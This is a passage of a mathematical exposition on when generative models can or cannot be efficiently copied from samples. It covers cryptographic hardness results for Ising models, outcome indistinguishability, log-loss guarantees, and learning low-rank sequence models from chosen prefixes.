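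In a toy case with $p=23$, $g=2$, $g^a=4$ and key 5, the input 01 first gives $2^5=32$, which leaves remainder 9 when divided by 23. Next, $4^9$ leaves remainder 13, which is above 11, so the output is $23-13=10$. To recover the key from the output, we start with 10, which isn't a square modulo 23 and so must have come from 13. The exponent that turns 4 into 13 is 9, and the exponent that turns 2 into 9 is 5, the key.

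With large numbers, finding these exponents is the discrete logarithm problem, for which no efficient classical algorithm is known. A large error-corrected quantum computer can solve it efficiently, using $x$ to determine the base at each step. It can therefore recover the key from a single sample and produce an exact generator that runs on an ordinary computer. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, no efficient classical learner succeeds even with polynomially many samples.

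### When the learner knows the distribution

A learner fails on these classes because it lacks a key. Risteski and Vuong point out that anyone with a description of $f$ can easily generate the pairs $(x,f(x))$. Digital signatures allow a stronger result, in which the learner knows exactly which distribution it must copy and still can't generate from it.

In 1996 Naor used digital signatures to show that evaluating a distribution can be easier than generating samples from it, because anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the secret key can make new ones. In 2015 De, Diakonikolas and Servedio applied the idea to logical formulas whose solutions encode signed messages.

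In May 2026 Risteski and Vuong extended this line of work to Ising models, which physicists introduced to describe magnets and which statisticians and computer scientists use as a test case for sampling algorithms. An Ising model is a distribution over $N$ spins $x_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$:

$$P(x)\propto\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_i h_ix_i\Big).$$

A positive $J_{ij}$ makes spins $i$ and $j$ tend to agree, and a positive $h_i$ makes spin $i$ more likely to be $+1$. For example, two spins with $J_{12}=J_{21}=1$ and no fields agree with probability $e/(e+e^{-1})$, about 0.88.

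Earlier work had found a threshold at 1 for the spectral width of these models, which is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the table $J$. Below this threshold, efficient algorithms can sample from the model given $J$ and $h$, and can also learn a generator from samples alone. Risteski and Vuong proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for any constant $\gamma>1$ there is a family of models with spectral widths between 1 and $\gamma$ for which no efficient learner finds a generator, even when given the exact values of $J$ and $h$ along with polynomially many samples.

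The learner could have estimated $J$ and $h$ from samples anyway. The interactions and field at each spin add up to at most a constant in these models, and known algorithms efficiently learn the parameters of all such models. So for this family, a learner can find the parameters in polynomial time but can't sample from the distribution that quickly. Risteski and Vuong report that Koehler and others had found Ising models for which a generator is instead easier to learn than the parameters.

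Many models past the threshold are still easy to sample from. The two-spin example has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$, so its spectral width is 2, but anyone can sample from it by listing its four configurations.

### Writing a signature check as an Ising model

The construction starts from the circuit that checks signatures. Its inputs are the public key, a message and a signature, and it consists of NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. The Ising model has one spin for every input bit and one for every gate's output. Interactions between pairs of spins then have to penalise configurations in which a gate has the wrong output. For a gate with inputs $a,b$ and output $c$, written as 0s and 1s, one penalty that works is

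$$ab-2(a+b)(1-c)+3(1-c).$$

This is 0 when $c$ is the correct output and at least 1 otherwise. For example, when $a=b=1$, it is 0 if $c=0$ and 1 if $c=1$. It contains only products of two variables, so it fits the form of an Ising model.

With $m$ spins, up to $2^m$ configurations contain an error, so the penalties have to grow with $m$ to keep the total probability of these configurations small. Strong fields then fix the spins for the public key, and another field forces the last gate to output "valid". The resulting model is exponentially close to the uniform distribution over correctly signed messages. Anyone can compute its $J$ and $h$ from the public key, so giving them to a learner reveals nothing secret.

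If a learner could produce new typical configurations of this model, a forger could use it to break the signature scheme. Under the standard definition of security, the forger can request signatures on messages of its choice and wins if it then signs any other message. The forger requests signatures on random messages, fills in the gate outputs and gives the results to the learner as samples, together with $J$ and $h$. If the learner's output encodes a valid signature on a new message, the forger wins. This has negligible probability if the scheme is secure, so almost every output either repeats a message from the samples or contains an invalid signature.

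Risteski and Vuong use a signature scheme that Waters published in 2005. Its security depends on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody can efficiently compute $g^{\alpha\beta}$ from $g$, $g^\alpha$ and $g^\beta$. The scheme works in groups with a pairing, a function $e$ that satisfies $e(u^a,v^b)=e(u,v)^{ab}$. The pairing makes it easy to check whether a proposed value $z$ equals $g^{\alpha\beta}$, since this is true exactly when $e(g,z)=e(g^\alpha,g^\beta)$, but it gives no evident way to compute $g^{\alpha\beta}$. A large quantum computer could do so by first computing $\alpha$ from $g^\alpha$, so this hardness result, like that of Sweke and colleagues, holds only for classical learners.

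### Getting close to the threshold

The interactions in this first model are so strong that it is far past the threshold. The rest of the proof replaces each spin with a large group of weakly interacting spins whose majority plays the role of the original spin.

The threshold is 1 because such groups can store a bit only above it. When every pair in a group of $r$ spins interacts with strength $\beta/r$, the spectral width is about $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 1, a typical configuration has nearly equal numbers of $+1$s and $-1$s, but if $\beta$ is above 1, one value has a clear majority, which encodes the bit. For $\gamma=1.1$ the construction uses $\beta=1.05$, and about 69% of the spins in a large group then point the same way. Many weak links between two groups act like one strong interaction between the original spins.

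The majorities reproduce the original probabilities only to within about 4%. The forger has to give the learner many samples from the new model, and small errors in each would add up until the whole collection looked wrong. The forger therefore estimates the error for each signed message and compensates by discarding at most about 8% of the messages at random. It then draws the individual spins in each group to match the required majority. Risteski and Vuong show that all of this takes polynomial time.

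The polynomial is large, however, and the number of spins in the final model grows at least as fast as $m^{12}$, up to constants and logarithms. A signature check with 1,000 input bits and gates would need around $10^{36}$ spins. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with size but doesn't produce an example that anyone could run.

### Repeating the data or producing near-impossible outputs

The final theorem describes how an efficient learner fails on a random member of the family. Under the usual form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, all but an exponentially small fraction of its outputs either repeat a message from the training data or belong to a set of invalid configurations whose total probability under the original distribution is at most $e^{-N^c}$ for some constant $c>0$. Risteski and Vuong call the first outcome memorisation and the second hallucination.

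In this theorem, an output counts as memorised if its message matches one in the data. The message is read from the majority spin in each group, and the signature is ignored. A learner could take a stored message, redraw the spins within each group and even replace the signature with another valid one for the same message, producing a configuration that never occurred in the data. This must still count as repetition, because making such variations requires no secret.

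Samples from the original almost never repeat a message or contain an invalid signature. The total variation distance between the original and any efficient learner's distribution is therefore close to 1, usually even when the learner has seen very many samples.

The theorem also rules out sample amplification, an easier task in which an algorithm turns $k$ samples into a slightly larger batch that looks like fresh draws. A genuine batch of $k+1$ samples almost certainly contains $k+1$ different messages, each with a valid signature. The data contains only $k$ samples, so an algorithm that produced such a batch would have forged at least one signature.

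### Why these parameters are not like a language model's weights

Someone who has a language model's weights can copy it, because the weights directly give the probability of the next token after any prefix. They can therefore generate a text by running the network once per token. The parameters of an Ising model don't directly give the corresponding probabilities for spins. With $J$ and $h$, one can easily compute how much more probable one complete configuration is than another. But drawing a configuration spin by spin requires the probability that the first spin is $+1$, which is a sum over $2^{N-1}$ configurations, and then a similar sum for each later spin.

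Having $J$ and $h$ is more like having a program that can score finished texts but can't write them. The secret signing key would be the counterpart of a language model's weights, because its holder can generate samples from these Ising models efficiently by picking a random message, signing it and filling in the remaining spins.

The hardness applies to a copier who has only a language model's outputs if the model contains a signing key. A network large enough to compute signatures could write random messages, each followed by its signature, and the copier couldn't efficiently learn to generate such texts.

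## Judging a copy by the tests it passes

Under the Noisy Parity Assumption, no efficient test can distinguish noisy parity from fair coin flips without the secret. A program that only flips coins is still a bad copy by the measures used so far, because with 1,000 input bits and 10% noise, a string of 1,001 fair coin flips is at total variation distance 0.4 from the original.

If such a test existed, a learner could use it to find the secret subset $S$ one position at a time. For position 7, the learner replaces the seventh bit of every example with a fresh coin flip and leaves the labels alone. If position 7 is outside $S$, the results are still noisy parity examples. If it is in $S$, each label depends on a bit that no longer appears in the string, so the results look exactly like coin flips. The test distinguishes these two cases, so a thousand such checks, one for each position, reveal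 $S$.

The pairs $(x,f_k(x))$ from a pseudorandom function are a more extreme case. As Risteski and Vuong point out, uniform bits would pass any efficient test by someone who lacks the key. But almost no random string is a correct pair, so the total variation distance is close to 1. Whether uniform bits count as a copy therefore depends on who tests them.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this idea into a standard for models learned from data. They had predictions about people in mind, such as whether a patient will be alive in five years. Nature draws an individual $i$ from a population and then an outcome $o^*_i$, which is 1 with an unknown probability $p^*_i$. A predictor gives its own probability $\tilde p_i$, from which one can draw an artificial outcome $\tilde o_i$. A test $A$ receives an individual with one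 of these outcomes and accepts or rejects. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every $A$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i)\text{ accepts}]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)\text{ accepts}]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the test's advantage. The definition applies to text if $i$ is a prefix and the outcome is whether a certain token comes next. For noisy parity, $i$ is the string $x$, the outcome is its label, and the coin-flipping copy always predicts ½.

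A predictor that meets this standard can be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues imagine that every person's outcome is fixed in advance, half of them 1 and half 0, and that no efficient observer can guess which people have which outcome. Predicting ½ for everyone then passes every efficient test, although each prediction is off by ½.

A tester may have access to more than the outcomes. In the example of a medical board that audits a survival predictor, there are four levels:

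- With no access, the board reads patient files with real or artificial outcomes.
- With sample access, it also sees the predicted probability for each patient in the files.
- With oracle access, it can request a prediction for any patient, including invented ones.
- With code access, it can read the program.

A predictor can pass at one level and fail at the next. Suppose every true probability is ½, but the predictor has assigned each patient a 0 or a 1 by a single coin flip. A board that sees only outcomes can't detect the flaw, because about half the patients in any group it can easily describe have outcome 1, whether the outcomes come from nature or the predictor. A board that also sees the predictions can check whether each outcome equals its prediction. The two always match when the outcomes come from the predictor, but only half the time when they come from nature. A copied language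 model would have the same flaw if it always gave the same randomly chosen answer to each question.

Oracle access helps only if the queries depend on the case being tested. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a tester makes all its queries in advance and keeps only a short summary of the answers, a test of the same size with sample access does just as well.

These tests judge one case at a time. A tester with $m$ cases could replace nature's outcomes with artificial ones one by one, and some replacement must account for at least $1/m$ of the total advantage. So if no single-case test with oracle access has an advantage above 0.0001, then no test of similar size on 1,000 cases has an advantage above 0.1.

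### Groups and calibration

The two lower levels correspond to multi-accuracy and multicalibration, two conditions from research on algorithmic fairness that Hébert-Johnson and others studied in 2018. Multi-accuracy requires the average prediction to be right in every group on a given list. Multicalibration also requires that, among the members of each group who receive the prediction $v$, a fraction of about $v$ have outcome 1.

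Any group defines a test that accepts when the individual belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. The test's advantage is the predictor's average error in the group times the group's share of the population. If the predictions are 20 percentage points too high for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the advantage is only 0.002. Conversely, any no-access test defines two groups, the individuals it accepts with outcome 1 and those it accepts with outcome 0. A predictor that is accurate on average in both groups passes the test. Multicalibration corresponds to sample access in the same way, once the predictor rounds its probabilities to a fixed grid.

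For a copied language model, the groups are kinds of prompt. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a copy can be completely wrong on one kind of prompt that makes up 1% of all prompts and still pass every test.

### Correcting a model until it passes

Dwork and colleagues construct their predictors with a loop:

1. Start by predicting ½ for everyone.
2. Look for a test $A$ whose acceptance rate on nature's outcomes differs from its rate on the predictor's outcomes by more than $\varepsilon$. Call the difference $\Delta$. If there is no such test, stop.
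3. Add $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,\delta(i)$ to each prediction, where $\delta(i)=A(i,1)-A(i,0)$ and $A$ counts as 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. Cut off any result below 0 or above 1, then return to step 2.

Suppose half of the questions put to a model concern chemistry, and the model answers "yes" to these with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.3. The predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 for "yes" on the chemistry questions. A test that accepts only "yes" answers about chemistry then accepts 45% of the original's answers and 25% of the predictor's, so $\Delta=0.2$ and the loop raises the chemistry predictions to 0.6. If the loop picks the same test again, $\Delta$ is 0.15 and the predictions rise to 0.675.

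Each correction brings the predictor closer to the truth, which limits how many there can be. Measure the remaining error by $\varphi=\mathbb{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)^2]$. The test's advantage is related to this error by $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)\,\delta(i)]$, so one correction lowers $\varphi$ by at least

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[(p^*_i-p_i)\,\delta(i)]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(i)^2]\ \ge\ \Delta^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\ >\ \frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

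Limiting predictions to the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the error. Since $\varphi$ starts at ¼ or less, the loop makes at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, which is 33 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 3,333 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the chemistry example, the first correction lowers $\varphi$ from 0.1 to 0.065.

The number of corrections doesn't depend on how complicated the truth is. If the tests are circuits of size $s$, then with no access or sample access the final predictor has size of order $s/\varepsilon^2$. Oracle access can make it larger, because a test that makes $q$ queries needs $q$ copies of the current predictor inside it. Each correction therefore multiplies the size, and the final predictor can reach $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. For code access the bound is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

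Some of this growth is probably unavoidable, because a tester with oracle access can use the predictor's answers in its own computations. If any passing predictor has to compute a fairly hard function on one part of the population, a quick test can use its answers there to check a harder function on another part. Dwork and colleagues chain many such steps by counting larger and larger cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. If counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe, some quick tests can be passed only by a predictor far slower than the tests.

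### Finding the test

The bound on corrections doesn't include the time needed for step 2. Up to a constant factor, $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to estimate the advantage of all $N$ tests in one round, but trying every test takes time proportional to $N$. The general search problem is notoriously hard. It is a form of agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that fits the data nearly as well as possible when no rule fits perfectly.

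For noisy parity, the difficulty is all in finding the right test. Suppose the class contains $2^{1000}$ tests, one for each subset of positions, and each test accepts if the label equals the parity of $x$ on its subset. Around 70,000 samples per round would be enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Only the test for the secret $S$ separates the original from a copy that picks labels by coin flip, accepting 90% of the original's strings and 50% of the copy's. If someone gave the learner this test, the loop would change the prediction for strings with odd parity on $S$ from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.8, and on towards 0.9. Without that help, the learner would have to solve noisy parity to find the test.

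Coin flips pass every efficient test in the sense that they pass any such test chosen before the secret $S$ is drawn, for almost every $S$. The class of all small circuits can still detect them, because it includes a circuit with $S$ wired in.

Under the Noisy Parity Assumption, no efficient learner can find a model that passes every test in this larger class. If no parity test has an advantage above 0.01 against a model, the model must predict the correct label for at least 78% of strings. A learner that found such a model could then recover $S$ from its predictions, as in the proof about evaluators.

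### Generators of huge objects

The loop predicts single outcomes, whereas a generator has to produce whole strings. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) uses the same approach to imitate objects too large to read, such as a function on all 100-bit strings or a network with exponentially many nodes.

In one setting, the learner sees random members of an unknown set of strings, so the original is the uniform distribution over that set. Each test accepts the strings in a set of its own. Hu and colleagues prove that an efficient learner can produce a model that passes all the tests, and from which anyone can draw new strings, if the unknown set contains a constant fraction of all strings and there is an efficient way to find a test with a noticeable advantage whenever a good one exists. Their learner repeatedly corrects its model. It also keeps the size of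 the model's set about right, because the corrections may otherwise stop making progress.

The condition on the set's size excludes signatures, because correctly signed messages are a vanishing fraction of all strings. Hu and colleagues do extend the method to some sparse objects, namely networks with few links and no densely linked parts. A test here checks whether a random link runs from one given set of nodes to another. The learner's model passes these tests but gets the original's most basic property, its sparsity, wrong. It produces dense networks, in which the number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes.

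All these tests receive random samples. The task becomes infeasible if a test can look up any entry it chooses. For example, a function might assign an arbitrary yes or no to each 100-bit string, with one test per string that looks up the string's value and accepts if it is yes. Each test is trivial, but a model that passes them all must be more likely than not to give the right answer on every string. Hu and colleagues prove that even a learner that can look up entries itself would have to query all $2^{100}$ strings in the worst case.

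They also show that a model may need to be nearly as complex as the tests it has to pass. For any limit on model size, up to an exponentially large one, there is a function and a test only moderately larger than the limit such that the test can tell the function apart from every model within the limit, with an advantage above ⅓. Pseudorandom functions can pass tests far more complex than themselves, but they imitate pure randomness, which has no particular values to get right.

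### What a low log loss guarantees

People usually train language models by minimising log loss rather than by searching for tests. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that minimising log loss can achieve the same result as searching for tests. Each of their tests receives a prefix of the original's text and the next $k$ tokens, written by either the original or the copy. They average a test's advantage over all positions in the text.

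If a test flags the copy's continuations more often than the original's, with advantage $\alpha$, one can improve the copy by multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by $e^{-\alpha}$ and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Doing this for successive blocks of $k$ tokens lowers the log loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For $\alpha=0.1$ and $k=10$, the reduction is at least 0.00025 nats per token.

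The networks in the theorem are recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. If a small network can run the test, a slightly larger version of the copy can include the correction. So the trainer finds the network with the lowest loss at one size and at the next size up. If the larger network improves the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no test within the size bound has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller network. The loss can't keep falling by this amount, so a size chosen at random from a large enough range meets this condition with probability at least 0.9. The trainer doesn't need to know what the tests are.

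The theorem assumes that the trainer finds the best network of each size, and noisy parity shows how strong that assumption is. The label is one token in 1,001, so the parity test for $S$ has an average advantage of only $0.4/1001$, or about 0.0004, against a copy that guesses the label by coin flip. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guarantee therefore allows such a copy, even though it contains no information about the secret. A much smaller $\varepsilon$ rules it out, but then an efficient procedure for finding the best network would solve noisy parity.

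Running the network can be slow too, since the bound on its running time is exponential in $k$. Cao and Vempala argue that this is unavoidable for some texts, such as lists of large random numbers, each followed by its prime factors, because the factors are quick to check but hard to find.

The prefixes in these tests always come from the original, as they do in training. When a model generates a long text, it instead continues its own earlier output. Tewari notes that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can make the output worse. The theorem limits what a test can detect in the first $k$ tokens after a prefix from the original.

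A simpler guarantee also holds for all tests of this kind, efficient or not. If the copy's KL divergence per token is $\kappa$ nats, no test of $k$ tokens has an advantage above $\sqrt{k\kappa/2}$. The divergence of 0.01 bits per token from the first section limits tests of ten tokens to an advantage of 0.19, though it guarantees nothing over a thousand tokens.

### When someone can check

The owner of a noisy parity source needs about 20 strings to detect a copy that labels strings by coin flips. About 18 of the original's labels will match the secret parity, compared with about 10 of the copy's. If the owner accepts any source with at least 15 matches, they will wrongly reject the original about 1% of the time and wrongly accept the copy about 2% of the time. For a pseudorandom function, the holder of the key needs one string.

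With digital signatures, anyone who has the public key can tell signed messages from coin flips. A copy that replays stored messages would pass the signature check, but a tester who has the training data can see that the messages come from it. Risteski and Vuong note that such a test exposes every efficient learner's copy of their Ising models. Even without the training data, a tester could wait for the copy to repeat itself. If it picks at random from a million stored messages, a repeat is more likely than not within 1,200 outputs.

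So efficient learners can't meet even the weaker standard for signatures, although coin flips meet it for pseudorandom functions as long as the key stays secret. Many language model outputs are closer to signatures in this respect, because a user can run a program or have a computer check a proof without being able to write either.

### What a copier might aim for

| Aim | Requirement | Coin flips as a copy of noisy parity |
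|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | The original's parameters, or all of its probabilities | Fail |
| Statistical closeness | A small total variation distance | Fail, at a distance of 0.4 |
| Indistinguishability | No test in a stated class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ | Pass, unless the class includes the test for $S$ |
| Equal task performance | The original's score on a chosen task | Fail if the task is to predict labels, with 50% correct instead of 90% |

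A copier generally can't recover the exact parameters from outputs, because different parameters can define the same distribution. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Recovering the exact probabilities is a meaningful aim, but sampling error prevents it for most classes of distributions when the copier has only samples.

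A copy that is statistically close to the original is indistinguishable from it by any test that sees one output. If a class of tests can't distinguish a copy from the original, the copy gets nearly the same average score on any task whose scoring program belongs to the class, because a scorer that gives marks between 0 and 1 can act as a test that accepts with probability equal to the mark. If the class also includes tests that train another model on many outputs and measure its score, the copy's outputs are just as useful for that training as the original's.

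Equal performance on one task is a much weaker condition, and it may not be what the copier wants. Dwork and colleagues distinguish tests that a model should pass as often as possible from tests that it should pass only as often as the original does. If the original answers 80% of questions correctly and the copy 95%, the copy is better at the task but easier to tell from the original. That suits someone who wants a capable model, but not someone who wants to study the original's mistakes.

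Benchmarks usually come with an answer key, so the scorer is like the person who knows $S$. A copy may therefore satisfy every judge who lacks the key and still score no better than chance on the benchmark.

The four levels of outcome indistinguishability differ in what the tester may do with the copy. None of them lets the tester query the original, because a real outcome, such as a patient's next five years, happens only once. But anyone with access to a language model can run it again on the same prefix. If a tester could submit the same 1,000-bit string to the noisy parity source twice, the two labels would agree 82% of the time. A label from the coin-flipping copy would agree with the original's only 50% of the time, so the tester could detect the copy without knowing the secret.

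## Sampling continuations of chosen prefixes

A learner that can choose prefixes and submit each one any number of times can solve noisy parity with a few thousand queries. Kakade and colleagues describe the method. To find out whether position 7 is in the secret subset $S$, the learner submits an input with a 1 in position 7 and 0s everywhere else. The correct label is 1 if position 7 is in $S$ and 0 if it isn't. The source flips the label with probability $\eta$, independently on each query, so the learner repeats the query and takes the majority label.

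After $m$ repeats, the majority can be wrong only if the source flipped at least half of the labels, although it flips a fraction $\eta$ on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}]\le e^{-2m(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

With $n$ positions, the chance of any mistake is at most $n$ times as large. It is below $\delta$ if

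$$m\ge\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

For 100 bits, 10% noise and $\delta=0.01$, the right side is 28.8, so 29 repeats per position, or 2,900 queries in all, recover the whole secret with at least 99% probability. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the repeats needed here, and exact binomial probabilities show that 13 are enough. For 1,000 bits, 36 repeats per position, or 36,000 queries in all, are enough, while block merging needs around $2^{125}$ random examples.

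This shortcut doesn't work with random examples, because any particular 100-bit input appears with probability $2^{-100}$. A chosen input isolates one position without summing examples, the step that weakens the signal in block merging.

The method works only if the learner knows in advance that the source is a noisy parity. For an unknown sequence model, the learner first has to work out which prefixes are worth submitting.

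### From automata to distributions

Dana Angluin solved a noiseless version of this problem in 1987 with an algorithm called L\*. It learns a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string, changes state according to each symbol, and accepts or rejects at the end. The algorithm can choose any string and find out whether the machine accepts it.

L\* keeps a table with a row for each chosen prefix and a column for each chosen ending. Each cell records whether the machine accepts that prefix followed by that ending. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s accepts the empty prefix and rejects the prefix 1, so it has at least two states. If the only column so far is the empty ending, the prefix 11 has the same row as the empty prefix, so L\* tentatively assigns both to the same state. When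 every one-symbol extension of a listed prefix matches a listed row, the table defines a complete automaton, which L\* tests on further strings. A wrong prediction supplies an ending that separates two prefixes L\* had merged. Each correction reveals a new state, so there can't be more corrections than states.

For a distribution over strings, each cell contains the probability of a future instead of yes or no. Few prefixes then have exactly the same row, but if the distribution has low rank, every row is a weighted sum of a few others. A hidden Markov model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$, because the past affects the future only through the probabilities of the $S$ states.

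Kakade and colleagues adapted L\* to such distributions under two kinds of access: conditional sampling, and an exact conditional probability oracle, which takes a history and a complete future and returns the probability of that future given the history.

With exact probabilities, the algorithm closely follows L\*. For each length, it keeps a few histories and a few test futures whose table is invertible, and uses them to predict the probabilities of other strings. It then draws strings from the original and checks the predictions. Each wrong prediction gives a new history and a new future that raise the rank of one table by one, which can happen at most $rT$ times for rank $r$ and length $T$. The resulting theorem is that the algorithm learns every distribution of rank $r$ over binary strings to within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in time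 polynomial in $r$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

Samples give only estimates of the table's cells, and inverting the estimated table can greatly magnify the errors. Long futures make this worse because their probabilities are all tiny. If 50 bits of a noisy parity string and its label remain, every future has probability around $2^{-50}$, whatever the history.

Kakade and colleagues therefore divide the probability of each future by its average over a small set of reference histories. For noisy parity, they need two reference histories, one with even parity so far and one with odd. At 10% noise, the ratio is 1.8 for futures whose label agrees with the history's parity and 0.2 for the others, a difference that is easy to detect. They measure how well this works by a quantity called fidelity, which is high, roughly, when histories with different futures are easy to tell apart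 from samples. The definition uses the rescaled table multiplied by its transpose, with histories weighted by their probabilities. A distribution has fidelity $\Delta$ if, for each length, some set of at most $1/\Delta$ reference histories makes every nonzero eigenvalue of this product at least $\Delta$.

Noisy parity has a fidelity of at least $(1-2\eta)^2/2$, or 0.32 at 10% noise, for strings of any length. The models that Hsu and colleagues' spectral algorithm can learn from pairs and triples of symbols also qualify, as long as their pair tables are far from losing rank. For the two-state example, in which $a$ mostly emits 0 and $b$ mostly emits 1, the general bound gives a fidelity of at least 0.02.

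The second theorem says that conditional samples are enough to learn any distribution of rank $r$ in time polynomial in $1/\Delta$ and the other parameters. But some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity $\Delta$, for instance when two histories lead to futures that differ only in a very rare event. Kakade and colleagues couldn't show that a distribution simplified by ignoring such differences would still have low rank, and they left open whether conditional samples suffice for every distribution of low rank.

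### A small set of spanning prefixes

In 2024 Liu and Moitra proved that sampling continuations of chosen prefixes is enough to learn any low-rank language model efficiently. For a model of rank $S$, their algorithm chooses at most $S$ prefixes of each length. It represents the distribution of continuations after almost any other prefix as a weighted sum of the distributions after the chosen ones.

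Large weights magnify errors in the stored distributions, even when the large positive and negative terms themselves cancel. Some choice of prefixes always keeps every weight between −1 and 1. If each row of the table is treated as a vector in $S$-dimensional space, the $S$ rows that enclose the largest volume give such a choice. If another row needed a weight of 3 on one of them, putting it in that row's place would triple the volume, so the original volume could not have been the largest. The algorithm allows weights between −2 and 2. It keeps swapping rows as long as a swap at least doubles the volume, and it soon stops because the volume is bounded.

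A random sample of polynomially many prefixes is enough, even though exponentially many are possible. The sample covers nearly all the prefixes that the original model is likely to produce, and in the proof the exceptions count toward the permitted error.

Each row is also exponentially long. To estimate the probability of a 50-symbol future, the learner submits each prefix of that future in turn, estimates the probability of the next symbol by counting, and multiplies the results. If every next-symbol estimate is within total variation distance $\varepsilon/T$ of the truth, the implied distribution over strings of length $T$ is within $\varepsilon$. The learner stores each estimate and reuses it when the same prefix recurs. Otherwise two estimates for the same prefix could disagree, and the table might not correspond to any distribution.

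The learner then samples futures that follow the candidate prefixes. For each prefix, it records the probability of every sampled future, divided by that future's average probability over all the candidates. This turns a row with $2^{50}$ entries into a list of polynomial length. Liu and Moitra prove that these lists nearly preserve the distances between all the weighted sums the algorithm needs.

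### One step with a rank-2 model

The copy writes one symbol at a time. Suppose it has written $x$ and holds weights $\alpha_h$ on the stored prefixes $h$ of the same length, so that

$$P(\cdot\mid x)=\sum_h\alpha_h\,P(\cdot\mid h).$$

The same weights applied to the stored next-symbol probabilities give $P(o\mid x)$ for each symbol $o$. After the copy draws $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\cdot\mid xo)=\sum_h\alpha_h\,\frac{P(o\mid h)}{P(o\mid x)}\,P(\cdot\mid ho).$$

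The prefixes $ho$ on the right are one symbol longer, and most of them aren't in the stored set for that length. The copy must therefore write the future after each $ho$ as a weighted sum of the futures after the stored prefixes of that length. The weights are the change-of-basis coefficients.

The two-state example has rank 2, so two prefixes of each length are enough. The best choices are the most extreme ones, 00 and 11 for length two and 000 and 111 for length three. Suppose the copy has written 10. The future after 10 is 0.67 times the future after 00 plus 0.33 times the future after 11. The next symbol is 0 with probability 0.72 after 00 and 0.36 after 11, so after 10 it is 0 with probability

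$$0.67\times0.72+0.33\times0.36\approx0.60.$$

Suppose the copy draws a 0. The new weights are $0.67\times0.72/0.60\approx0.80$ on the future after 000 and $0.33\times0.36/0.60\approx0.20$ on the future after 110. The prefix 000 is in the stored set but 110 isn't, so we replace the future after 110 with 0.60 times the future after 000 plus 0.40 times the future after 111. This gives weights of $0.80+0.20\times0.60=0.92$ on 000 and $0.20\times0.40=0.08$ on 111. The fourth symbol is then 0 with probability 0.70. The copy stores nothing about 10 or 100, and it doesn't represent the states $a$ and $b$.

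### Keeping the errors from multiplying

In this example, all the weights are positive and add up to 1, so combining the stored distributions only averages their errors. At higher ranks, some weights can be negative. If a distribution over futures is the sum of two stored ones minus a third, its error can be three times as large as theirs. In the worst case, the error triples at every step and is about 3.5 billion times as large after 20 steps.

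The learner can also use the fact that, for nearly all prefixes, the true distribution of the future, $z$, lies in the set $K$ of weighted sums whose weights are small. When the updated estimate $w$ has drifted outside $K$, the learner can replace it with a nearby point of $K$. The nearest point in total variation distance is a poor choice, because it may lie on the far side of $w$ from $z$. If $w$ is at distance $d$ from $z$, the replacement is only guaranteed to be within $2d$ of $z$, and repeated doubling, like tripling, makes the error bound grow exponentially.

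Liu and Moitra choose the point $z^*$ of $K$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(z^*\,\|\,w)$ instead. This point satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,z^*)\le\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,w)$$

for every $z$ in $K$, so the correction can't increase the divergence from the truth, even though the learner doesn't know what the truth is.

The proof is short. Since $z^*$ is the minimum, moving from it a little way towards $z$ can't reduce the divergence from $w$. The derivative in that direction is therefore at least 0, which means that

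$$\sum_j(z_j-z^*_j)\log\frac{z^*_j}{w_j}\ge0.$$

The sum over the $z_j$ terms is $\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,w)-\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,z^*)$. The sum over the $z^*_j$ terms is $\mathrm{KL}(z^*\,\|\,w)$, which is never negative, so the first sum isn't negative either.

For example, suppose there are four possible futures, the truth is $z=(0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)$, and the estimate is $w=(0.35,0.15,0.25,0.25)$. Let $K$ be the line segment from $z$ to $(0.35,0.15,0.35,0.15)$. Every point of $K$ is at total variation distance 0.1 from $w$, so the nearest-point rule could return the far end, which is at distance 0.2 from the truth. The KL rule returns $(0.302,0.198,0.302,0.198)$, and the divergence from the truth falls from 0.063 bits for $w$ to 0.032 bits.

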